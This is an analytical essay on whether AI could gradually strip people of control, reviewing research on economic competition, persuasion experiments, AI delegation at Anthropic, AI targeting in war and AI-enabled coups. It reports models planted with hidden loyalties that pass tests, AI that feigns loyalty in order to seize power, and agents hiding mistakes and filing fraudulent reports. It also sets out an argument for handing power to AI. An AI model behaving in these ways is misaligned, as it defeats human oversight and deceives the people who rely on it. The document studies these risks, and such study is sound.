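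Good advice to each user can still lead to a bad result for everyone. A company that asks an AI whether to automate may learn that it will lose its customers if it doesn't. A minister who asks about human police will learn how much more they cost than machines. The advice is correct in both cases, but the AIs can't stop the company's rivals or the neighbouring country from automating.

AI could also help those rivals reach an agreement, by finding terms that suit both sides and checking whether either was cheating. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates to represent people's interests and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Such help is probably the best reason for hope, because their argument assumes that people who all want to keep control will fail to act together. But people would need to use these tools while they still had bargaining power. They would also need to be able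 to judge the AI's advice, an ability Sahoo expects to decay.

### Would owners stay in charge?

People might not need to work if they owned the companies that did the work. The Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* sets out the reasoning. If AI did all the work and gave everyone equally good investment advice, all investors would earn the same return, and each would keep the same share of a much larger total. Humans own almost everything today, so they would continue to.

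This would protect only people who had something to invest. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich earn higher returns, partly because large funds can hire better managers. Ownership might then keep a few people in charge while everyone else depended on them.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even the owners of capital would stay in charge. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics. Their wealth should have helped them when factories and railways needed a great deal of capital, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost most or all of their importance.

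Millidge thinks the same could happen to human owners. AI may create new kinds of capital that are worth far more than the old ones, as factories were worth more than fields. Investors would struggle to buy a share of everything, because most growth would come from new companies, and even today no fund can invest in every start-up. Human owners also couldn't charge each AI customer exactly what it was willing to pay, so independent AI agents would keep some of the gains and invest them, and even small gains would add up. The table applies his reasoning to ten rounds of investment, with the economy doubling in each round.

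| Share of their stake that human owners keep each round | Human share of all wealth after ten rounds | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 926 times as much |
| 90% | 35% | 357 times as much |
| 50% | 0.1% | The same |

Millidge thinks established owners today probably keep less than half of the value that growth creates. The table assumes nothing flows back to people, although AI agents might pay rent on human land. Even in the last row, human owners are no poorer than before, and Millidge thinks almost everyone might live in great abundance.

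Duvenaud makes the same comparison with the English aristocracy and adds that kings once had absolute power but became figureheads. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land, until others start to think it's decadent to use so much space and energy on a few human brains. He admits that this is one of the "fuzzier parts" of his argument, and that humans might keep collecting a small rent forever.

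*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares human owners of capital after AGI to aristocrats during industrialization. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that many aristocrats probably benefited from industrial change, and some became industrialists. The comparison also has a problem because the aristocrats lost to other people, who wanted wealth for themselves. If every AI obeyed its owner, new fortunes would still belong to humans unless the law let AI systems own property. Millidge concedes that companies have little direct reason to build independent agents, but he thinks they might do so by mistake or by giving AI a little more autonomy each year.

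His last reason does apply to obedient AI. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and usually step in only to prevent the worst abuses. If AI managers worked faster than shareholders could follow, people could own a company completely but have little influence over it.

Guive Assadi puts much more trust in property rights. He works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, and he made his case to Daniel Filan in the AXRP podcast episode *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (February 2026). He would let advanced AI systems earn wages and own things, so that they too would depend on property rights. Humans could live on their investments without doing any useful work.

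He compares the humans to Alaskans. The other 49 states could change the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, which he values at about a trillion dollars. They do not, because everyone else would wonder who was next and have less reason to work or invest. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent when the Bolsheviks seized most of Russia's land and factories.

Filan objected that AI systems could protect the property of everyone who did useful work while taking property from humans, who did none. Assadi replied that the weaker systems would expect newer ones to make them useless too, so they would not want to set that precedent. That argument depends on AI continuing to improve and on older systems being unable to keep up. Assadi asked why humans couldn't upgrade themselves if older systems could. Filan answered that engineers can inspect and change an AI much more easily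 than a brain.

Even if Assadi is right about theft, he has not shown that people would keep control. His scheme aims to prevent a violent uprising, and under it people do not own the AI systems that run the economy. They might keep their houses and incomes, as Millidge also thinks possible, and still have little say in where civilisation goes. Ownership therefore seems to protect people better against poverty than against losing control.

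### How much depends on competition?

In all these accounts, competition stops people from simply deciding to keep control. Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily, and Drago and Laine say the same of states that tax AI to pay for a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence.

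This pressure depends on how much human oversight slows economic growth. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one lets AI run everything and grows by 10 per cent a year. If oversight lowers the other country's growth by one percentage point, its economy will be about three-quarters the size of its rival's after thirty years. It could probably still defend itself and keep its institutions. If oversight lowers growth by five points, its economy will be only a quarter the size of its rival's, and its voters and generals may want to abandon oversight.

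Agreements between countries could reduce the pressure to hand decisions to AI, but they would have to outlast the race to AGI. That race ends when somebody builds it, while a country that wants people to keep making decisions must accept a competitive disadvantage for as long as they do. Companies within each country would need similar rules.

Ending competition would not make people necessary again. A world government, or a country that had won the AI race decisively, could easily afford human officials and a generous basic income. But it would have no rivals to make it value educated and willing citizens, and Duvenaud thinks such rivalry produced democracy. People would have to rely on their rulers' goodwill, or on limits they had placed on those rulers while people were still needed.

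## Is human influence already shrinking?

If AI has begun to weaken people's influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, some of the change should be measurable by now. But people can delegate a great deal without losing control, so we need to know both how much they have handed over and whether they could take it back.

### What could be measured

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, which they describe as stable in the United States for over a century. They would also track AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. For the state, they suggest measuring AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services, and using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand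 the law.

Labour's share of income can fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that it had been falling in most countries since the early 1980s, and they attributed about half of the fall to cheaper equipment such as computers. The share can also hold steady while people lose control. For example, a company might keep paying a thousand managers who approve whatever its AI recommends.

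The complexity of law has a similar weakness as a measure, since tax codes confused people long before AI. A more direct test would be to ask legislators what a new law requires without letting them use AI assistants.

The closest thing to data on AI's share of decisions is one company's record of how customers use its product. Anthropic classifies conversations with its AI model, Claude, by whether people work through a task with it or hand the task over. In late 2025, collaboration made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service. Businesses that build Claude into their own software handed tasks over much more often. By February 2026, the collaborative share had risen slightly in both groups, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026).

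These figures cover only three months, but they don't show a steady move towards delegation. They also count a request to tidy a spreadsheet the same as a request to choose a supplier. Most of this use looks like delegation that people could withdraw, although that would be harder for a business that had rebuilt its software around Claude than for a person with a subscription.

### Individual users

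The largest study of whether AI use disempowers individuals is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), which covers 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Their example is somebody deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, though she doesn't really believe that. Or she might send a public comment it drafted that misstates her position.

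Researchers can seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe. More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on such a short scale.

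Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or roughly 720 in the sample, users had adopted a distorted belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent, or roughly 270, they had done something at odds with their values, typically by sending a message that the AI had drafted, and some wrote afterwards, "It wasn't me." For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean 48,000 cases a day.

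The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but the researchers couldn't establish why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

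Users gave these conversations more approval than average. Among users who had actually been harmed, those who had sent an AI-written message they regretted tended to rate the conversation badly, but those who had adopted a false belief still rated it well. Apparently they often didn't notice that the AI had misled them. Approval ratings can feed into training, so a developer that relied on them might unintentionally make this problem worse. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

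The study probably underestimates the rates of actual harm, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. It also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately. Its definition of disempowerment excludes most lost skills, so the researchers don't think relying on GPS instead of the stars disempowers us. That is reasonable for a driver, but the study would also miss a gradual loss of expertise that could stop a ministry from taking back control of its food supply.

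In at least several hundred of these conversations, people seem to have lost some control over their own beliefs or actions, perhaps only temporarily. In the great majority, they were using AI as a tool and could stop. The study doesn't measure whether people have less influence over governments or companies, but it suggests how that might be connected to individuals' loss of control. If people who work with AI outcompete those who work without it, and their work reflects their own values less faithfully, then more of what an economy produces will fit nobody's values very well.

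### Political opinions

A vote gives people less control if somebody else can easily change the opinion behind it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans could change people's opinions. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average change relative to people who chatted about something non-political.

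| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, and their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI also beat the canvassers at raising money. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

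The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Slowing it down cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

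Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These participants had agreed to a conversation in which somebody tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people from three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could arise naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

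If the question had been on a ballot, the single open conversation would have moved the vote by 21 percentage points, and eight weeks of covert persuasion by 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the covert figure is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero. The covert effect was small but statistically significant on a finer scale that combined three questions.

The chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But frequency can't be the whole explanation. People whose usual conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive exchanges as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. A passing remark about basic income in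 a conversation about household bills is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

The gap between 1 point and 21 may overstate the difference in lasting influence, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much as the AI's did in the British experiments, about 3 points would remain some months later.

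A determined company could go further than Velez and colleagues, who changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept them restrained. It could also retrain its model to be more persuasive or slant the sources the model relies on. But Velez and colleagues had chosen an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they would expect even smaller effects in a heated election. The open conversation is a better guide to what a campaign might achieve if it could get voters to talk to its chatbot. In survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

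Neither experiment shows that people have lost control of their opinions. People who change their minds after an argument can change them back, and the British results suggest that many do. But a shift of one point could decide a close election, and the winner would stay in office after the effect had faded.

### Work inside an AI company

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work it gives to AI. Claude's share of contributions to the company's code was in the low single digits before February 2025, according to The Decoder, and above 80 per cent by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In September 2026 it was more than 90 per cent, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported these last two figures in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*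 (2026), citing Anthropic's filing for its planned sale of shares.

The volume of code is a poor measure of progress, let alone of who is in charge. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A forty-five-fold increase in code had evidently not produced a comparable increase in research.

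Another estimate bears more directly on human control. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. The estimate for August was 26 per cent (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the estimate would be too high if they were too generous to Claude. Humans also still supervise the projects that Claude leads. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, and they could check figures like this one.

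So far this looks like useful delegation. Anthropic's managers can stop a project or give it back to a person, and the company still employs people who know how to do the work. It could still choose to work without Claude, though it would be slower and its competitors might overtake it.

Supervision may be harder to keep up. By June, human review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If an engineer in 2024 needed an hour to check one day's code, checking 45 times as much at the same pace would take 45 hours. The company can slow down, check only a sample, or let AI do more of the checking, which somebody would still have to supervise. Competition makes slowing down the least attractive of these options.

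### Targeting in the Iran war

Governments have also begun to use AI for decisions they can't take back. In the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's November article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* describes press reports in which American officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

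Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school.

Even if both companies are right, the human decision could have been a weak safeguard. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 50 teams shared the work, each would have had about 72 minutes per target, which might be enough to check whether the database's description of a building was still accurate. A handful of officers approving every target would not have had time to do that. Nobody outside the military can tell which scenario is closer to the truth without knowing how many people reviewed each target, what they could see besides the system's recommendation, and how often they rejected it.

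Outdated intelligence can also kill people without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA blamed out-of-date maps. AI may speed up targeting so much that a strike based on an old error happens before anybody has had time to question it.

Commanders could have slowed the strikes or stopped using the system, though they couldn't have undone the results of earlier strikes. The government therefore didn't lose control of its AI, but officials may have lost effective control over individual decisions that they still had the formal power to make. The public evidence doesn't settle whether they did.

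### Governments that live on oil

The fear that governments will neglect people they no longer need relies on a comparison with oil states, which political scientists have debated for decades. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found some support for the idea that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for accountability, and signs that oil money pays for repression.

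Comparing countries in this way can mislead, because bad government may itself cause dependence on oil by keeping other industries from developing. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before they had found oil. They found that becoming more dependent on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and some of their results suggested that it helped democracy.

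Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised their oil industries and began to receive far more of the money. Oil made a transition to democracy less likely only after that. This seems to me a good reply, because the theory was about money that reaches the government. But it means the evidence for an effect comes from a few decades, and mostly from autocracies that stayed autocratic. It is much weaker evidence that an established democracy would stop serving its citizens if its revenue came from AI companies.

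None of these studies can show that AI has reduced anybody's influence. They do suggest also measuring how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies. But oil states have still needed soldiers and police, so we can't learn from their history what would happen if AI replaced soldiers and police too.

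## Who would hold control, and should humans keep it?

If machines did the work of soldiers and police, the ruler who commanded them would still be human, but nearly everyone else in the country would have lost control of their future. Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative, so the same situation can leave one group in control and another without it. It therefore matters which people would hold control, and whether people should hold it at all.

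### How a small group could seize power

Coups have always needed accomplices. If a plot needs 500 officers and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is less than 1 per cent. With only ten officers, it is about 90 per cent. Obedient AI could reduce the number needed from 500 to ten by taking over the planning, surveillance and fighting that used to require the other 490.

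*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. In one, a head of government acquires AI systems that are loyal to him personally, so he no longer needs willing soldiers. Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, which collapsed within three days, but robots that simply followed the chain of command would have stormed it.

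Hidden loyalties in AI models could help someone with no official position take control. An executive or engineer at an AI company might train a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. If ministries and armies bought the model, or the company used it to help build later models, the loyalty could spread for years before anyone used it.

A few people could take control without tampering with any AI system if they had exclusive access to the most capable ones. During a period of very fast progress, the few people running the leading project might have systems far better at planning, hacking and designing weapons than anyone else's. Those who wanted to stop them would have only weaker systems to help.

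An army made up mostly of people is still a strong protection against an AI-enabled coup, and so are rival developers with comparable systems. A race for a decisive lead weakens the protection that rivals offer, because its purpose is to leave them behind, and the secrecy that Katzke and Futerman expect of a race would make it harder to know who had access to the AI. The plotters would also run a risk, because they would have to trust the AI without the people who could have kept it in check. If it were only pretending to be loyal, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to take control itself.

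### When alignment helps the wrong people

The AI in a successful coup would be well aligned with whoever gave the orders, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't do what they want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that this creates a trade-off. Misaligned AGI might seize power for itself, and making it more obedient reduces that risk but makes a takeover by its operators more likely.

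Today's training methods already have this drawback. Developers often train a model on ratings of its answers to make it helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful, honest model is as useful to a poisoner as to a chemist, so preventing misuse depends largely on harmlessness. Users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, in which a model replaces the human raters, acknowledged that their method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

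Corrigibility means that people can correct a system's goals. This would be extremely valuable if the original goals turned out to be wrong, but it would also let a thief or a dictator who got hold of the system change its goals.

Some philosophers think alignment increases the risk of misuse by definition, because an aligned system does whatever its operators want, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. If developers aligned AGI with the interests of every being that matters morally, there would be nobody whose interests it ignored, and so nobody for it to exploit. But the developers could retrain it later, or a government could force them to. An AGI with firm goals of its own might refuse to help with a coup, but it would be harder to correct if those goals were bad.

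The table summarises how they expect several measures to affect each danger.

| Measure | Takeover by AI | Misuse by people |
|---|---|---|
| **Training AI to follow instructions more closely** | Less likely | More likely |
| **Making its goals easy to change** | Less likely | More likely |
| **Making it harder to trick with unusual prompts** | Little direct effect, though bad goals may be harder to fix | Less likely |
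| **Publishing a model's weights** | Unclear: more people can study it, but nobody can ensure that it stays aligned | Unclear: more people can misuse it, but it is harder to monopolise |
| **Slowing a race or requiring outside risk assessments** | Less likely | Less likely |

Because rules and institutions seldom reduce one danger by increasing the other, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would give them more weight than narrow technical fixes. Their approach assumes a government willing to limit its own use of AI as well as other people's.

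### Who sets an AI's limits?

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in court over limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

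An appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

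Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's analysis gives some support to both sides. An army that relies on a model its supplier can alter is vulnerable to hidden loyalties in that model, even if this supplier has planted none. But a government that accepts no limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons is demanding tools that would let its leaders stop depending on soldiers' cooperation.

Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, which is a good reason not to let the company set the limits. It is a weaker reason to let the Pentagon set them, because elections protect people only while somebody can make a president who loses leave office. Congress could pass a law setting limits that bind both the company and the military.

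*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (James O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that talk of superintelligence can draw attention away from power that people already hold. O'Sullivan writes that when company leaders warn that AI may destroy humanity while racing to build it, they present themselves as its reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions by a small number of people. He says the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements are dictated by an algorithm then gets less attention. He also criticises President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI for mentioning labour and civil rights but putting its most forceful obligations on developers of the largest models.

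The order is an awkward example, since those obligations fell on some of the companies that O'Sullivan accuses of using fear to avoid regulation. President Trump had also revoked it by the time O'Sullivan wrote. And a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to profit. But O'Sullivan is right that some people already lack the control that others might lose later. The warehouse worker has little control today, and a government can watch its citizens without superintelligence.

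### Would a human or an AI be the worse ruler?

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which the organisation calls a rough research note, leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse. Many people who fear an AI takeover assume instead that almost any human ruler would be better. The note argues that today's models are kinder, more patient and more honest than people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, while developers mostly reward models for behaving well, and can monitor them much more closely than a society can monitor its members.

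The AIs or people who seize power may not be typical, though. Suppose the values of possible rulers are scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better, and that the scores for AIs and for humans each follow a bell curve. With invented numbers, AIs average 60 and humans 50, but AIs vary more, with a standard deviation of 25 against 10. If only those who score below 30 seize power, the AIs that do so average about 18 and the humans about 26. The AI usurpers would then have worse values than the human ones, even though AIs have better values on average. If the standard deviation among humans is 20 instead, the average human usurper scores about 20, and the difference almost disappears.

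Forethought doubts that bad values are the main reason an AI would seize power. The AI's willingness to cooperate and obey the law probably matters more than its ultimate aims. Training might therefore fail to prevent a takeover but still give the AI some concern for human welfare. Human usurpers are more likely than AI ones to be ruthless and self-obsessed, and to hurt people out of revenge or sadism.

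There are also reasons to prefer a human takeover to an AI takeover. Most people value love, friendship and play, and a dictator who was rich and completely secure might have less reason to mistreat anyone. Future AI systems may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward them for finishing, so they might pursue projects that mean nothing to people. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong replied that various people there had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation.

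OpenAI agents have hidden mistakes and submitted fraudulent reports, which makes it harder to assume that models are more honest than people. Human dictators also die, and their successors sometimes change course, although a dictator could order AI to keep enforcing his wishes after his death. Whether a human or an AI usurper would be worse is too uncertain to justify helping one to keep out the other.

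### Is it good to control others?

Even a democracy that kept firm control of its AI might be doing something wrong. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, asks who is controlling whom. People admire self-control for its own sake, as part of virtue or dignity, but they think it wrong to control another adult, even when doing so causes no further harm. Controlling an AI can be a kind of self-control if the AI extends its users' agency, as when a hospital uses it to pursue the hospital's goals. If an AI were a person, losing control of it might be dangerous, but keeping control would resemble slavery.

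Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours. He still finds it objectionable to want complete control over a machine that looks and acts human, because of what that would symbolise, and he would avoid making such machines without a strong reason. Avoiding them would not remove the ethical problem if AI systems could be conscious regardless of how they looked.

People can avoid part of the dilemma because they can control the future without completely controlling every AI. Chin and colleagues cite Vacek (2023), who suggests in a reply to Nyholm that control over AI should be limited yet considerable. For example, a country might keep its AI systems away from the army and the power grid while forbidding their owners to mistreat them.

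### Rule by a friendly superintelligence

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a superintelligence, even if it was friendly and governed well. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory, under which people are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices at will. On this view, a horse whose rider lets it wander is not free, because the rider still holds the reins. Citizens can be free under a government partly because they could overthrow it, and Sparrow doubts that they could overthrow a superintelligence.

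Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that on this reasoning we should also hope that God does not exist, since even a perfectly good God could interfere at will. He also imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would have to allow the war, but one that could overrule us would prevent it. Luck thinks the second outcome is clearly better. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have while something could still stop us when stopping us was right. He compares this power to stop us to the power parents have over their children.

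An essay published by the University of Cambridge suggests that machines with better morals than ours might stop us from favouring our own tribes, and that losing the freedom to behave badly isn't always bad.

Luck's example works because he tells us that the superintelligence is right. The people it overruled would not know that, and a mistaken or dishonest system would give them an equally confident explanation. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call his approach highly problematic if we understand how the AI works, and even more so if we don't. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be a suitable ruler. He argues only that if its rule were bad, the loss of freedom need not be the reason. His comparison with parents is also limited, because parents' authority ends when their children grow up.

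In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023), the philosopher Simon Friederich proposes something between AGI that obeys people and AGI that rules them. He argues that AGI that always tried to do what its operators wanted would give them so much power that somebody would eventually abuse it. He suggests that democracies develop AGI as a social project over several generations, so that it lives alongside people without simply following anyone's orders. Such a system would be much less useful for a coup, but people would also have less power to correct it. A project lasting generations would be very hard to sustain during an AI race.

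### The case for handing over

Some writers want AI to take charge eventually. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI could make most high-stakes decisions better than people because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. He wants systems that reason about ethics and change their minds, rather than preserve the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century, and he compares them to a new generation that gradually takes over from the old.

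He argues that the best future depends on answering difficult moral questions correctly, such as whether it is good to create lives that are only slightly happy. He expects people to spend little time on these questions and often to ignore the answers. He guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best one, and that the future humans would produce by default would have less than 10 per cent of that, or less than 1 per cent of the best.

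Much of this gap comes from treating a failure to fill distant space with happy digital minds as an enormous loss. The gap would be far smaller for someone who cared mainly about people alive today and their descendants. Bentham's Bulldog offers such people a compromise in which humans keep the resources near Earth and AI directs the rest. This would be much like the galaxy Bales imagines, with people in charge only near Earth.

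He also compares handing power to AI with electing representatives, but voters can dismiss their representatives. In a podcast with him, Forethought asked whether a handover should be reversible. If people could take power back, they would still have ultimate control, as voters do, whereas an irreversible handover would be more like electing a government for life.

AI systems might deserve a say even if their decisions were no better than ours. If some of them had experiences that mattered morally, keeping humans in control could deny political rights to far more beings than handing over control would. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving them those rights, and accepts that they would eventually make nearly all decisions because there would be so many of them. In a country with 50 million human voters, 450 million AI voters would leave humans with 10 per cent of the vote.

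Developers can copy AI systems, so giving each copy a vote might let whoever owned the most computers choose the government. A right not to suffer cruelty doesn't create this problem, so people could grant AI systems that right well before deciding who should vote.

### Keeping control now and deciding later

Self-government may be worth having even when somebody else would govern better. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose work Nyholm discusses, counts control over one's environment, including political participation, among the capabilities that make up a good life. On this view, a population that AI governed perfectly would still lack something important, much as adults would if kind relatives made every decision for them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this loss may be small if the decisions affect billions of times more beings than there are humans. This disagreement is about values,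 so more capable AI would not settle it.

Both sides should worry about handing power to the wrong AI system, because that could be the last political decision people ever make. If they wait, they can still hand over power later. Bentham's Bulldog would hand it over only after strong evidence that AI systems were not scheming, and after they had made good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. He would also require stable preferences, which he says current models lack.

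Waiting can be the better choice even for someone who shares his low opinion of human government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a future under AI with good values is worth 1, every other future is worth 0, and AI that took charge today would have a 50 per cent chance of having good values. Handing over now is then worth 0.5. If waiting loses 5 per cent of the future's value but raises that chance to 90 per cent, waiting is worth about 0.86. Waiting would still be slightly better if it raised the chance only to 53 per cent.

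Bentham's Bulldog worries that measures to prevent a handover to AI in the short term could prevent it permanently. That worry is fair, since people in power rarely want to give it up. In the same example, if waiting raises the chance of good values to 90 per cent, waiting is better only if people are more than about 58 per cent likely to hand over eventually. But if a human-run future is worth more than half as much as one under good AI, waiting is better even if people never hand over.

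This option will not stay open by itself. A small group that seized power could make the choice for everyone else. Officials who could no longer judge an AI's advice might hand over control without realising it.

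## Are there stable futures in which people still steer?

People who want to keep control now and decide later whether to hand it over need an arrangement that will last until then. An arrangement is an equilibrium when nobody who could upset it would gain by doing so. In an established democracy, for example, a president who loses an election usually leaves because the army would not support an attempt to stay, and each officer would refuse partly because he expects the others to refuse.

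After AGI, the parties' abilities would keep changing, so an equilibrium between them might not last. For example, AI systems that depend on human technicians have a reason to keep them alive and willing to work, but that reason disappears once robots can repair the data centres. For people to keep steering, their power to choose also has to last, whatever they choose. If incorruptible machines enforced today's laws for ever, the arrangement would be extremely stable, but nobody would be steering.

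### One power or many

A world government, or a country that had won the AI race decisively, could let people make decisions slowly without being overtaken by a rival. Its stability would depend on whether a general, a faction or its own AI systems could take it over, and nobody outside could help if they did. If there were many powers, the others could survive a takeover of one, but each would be under pressure to copy whatever made its rivals stronger, including replacing its own people with AI.

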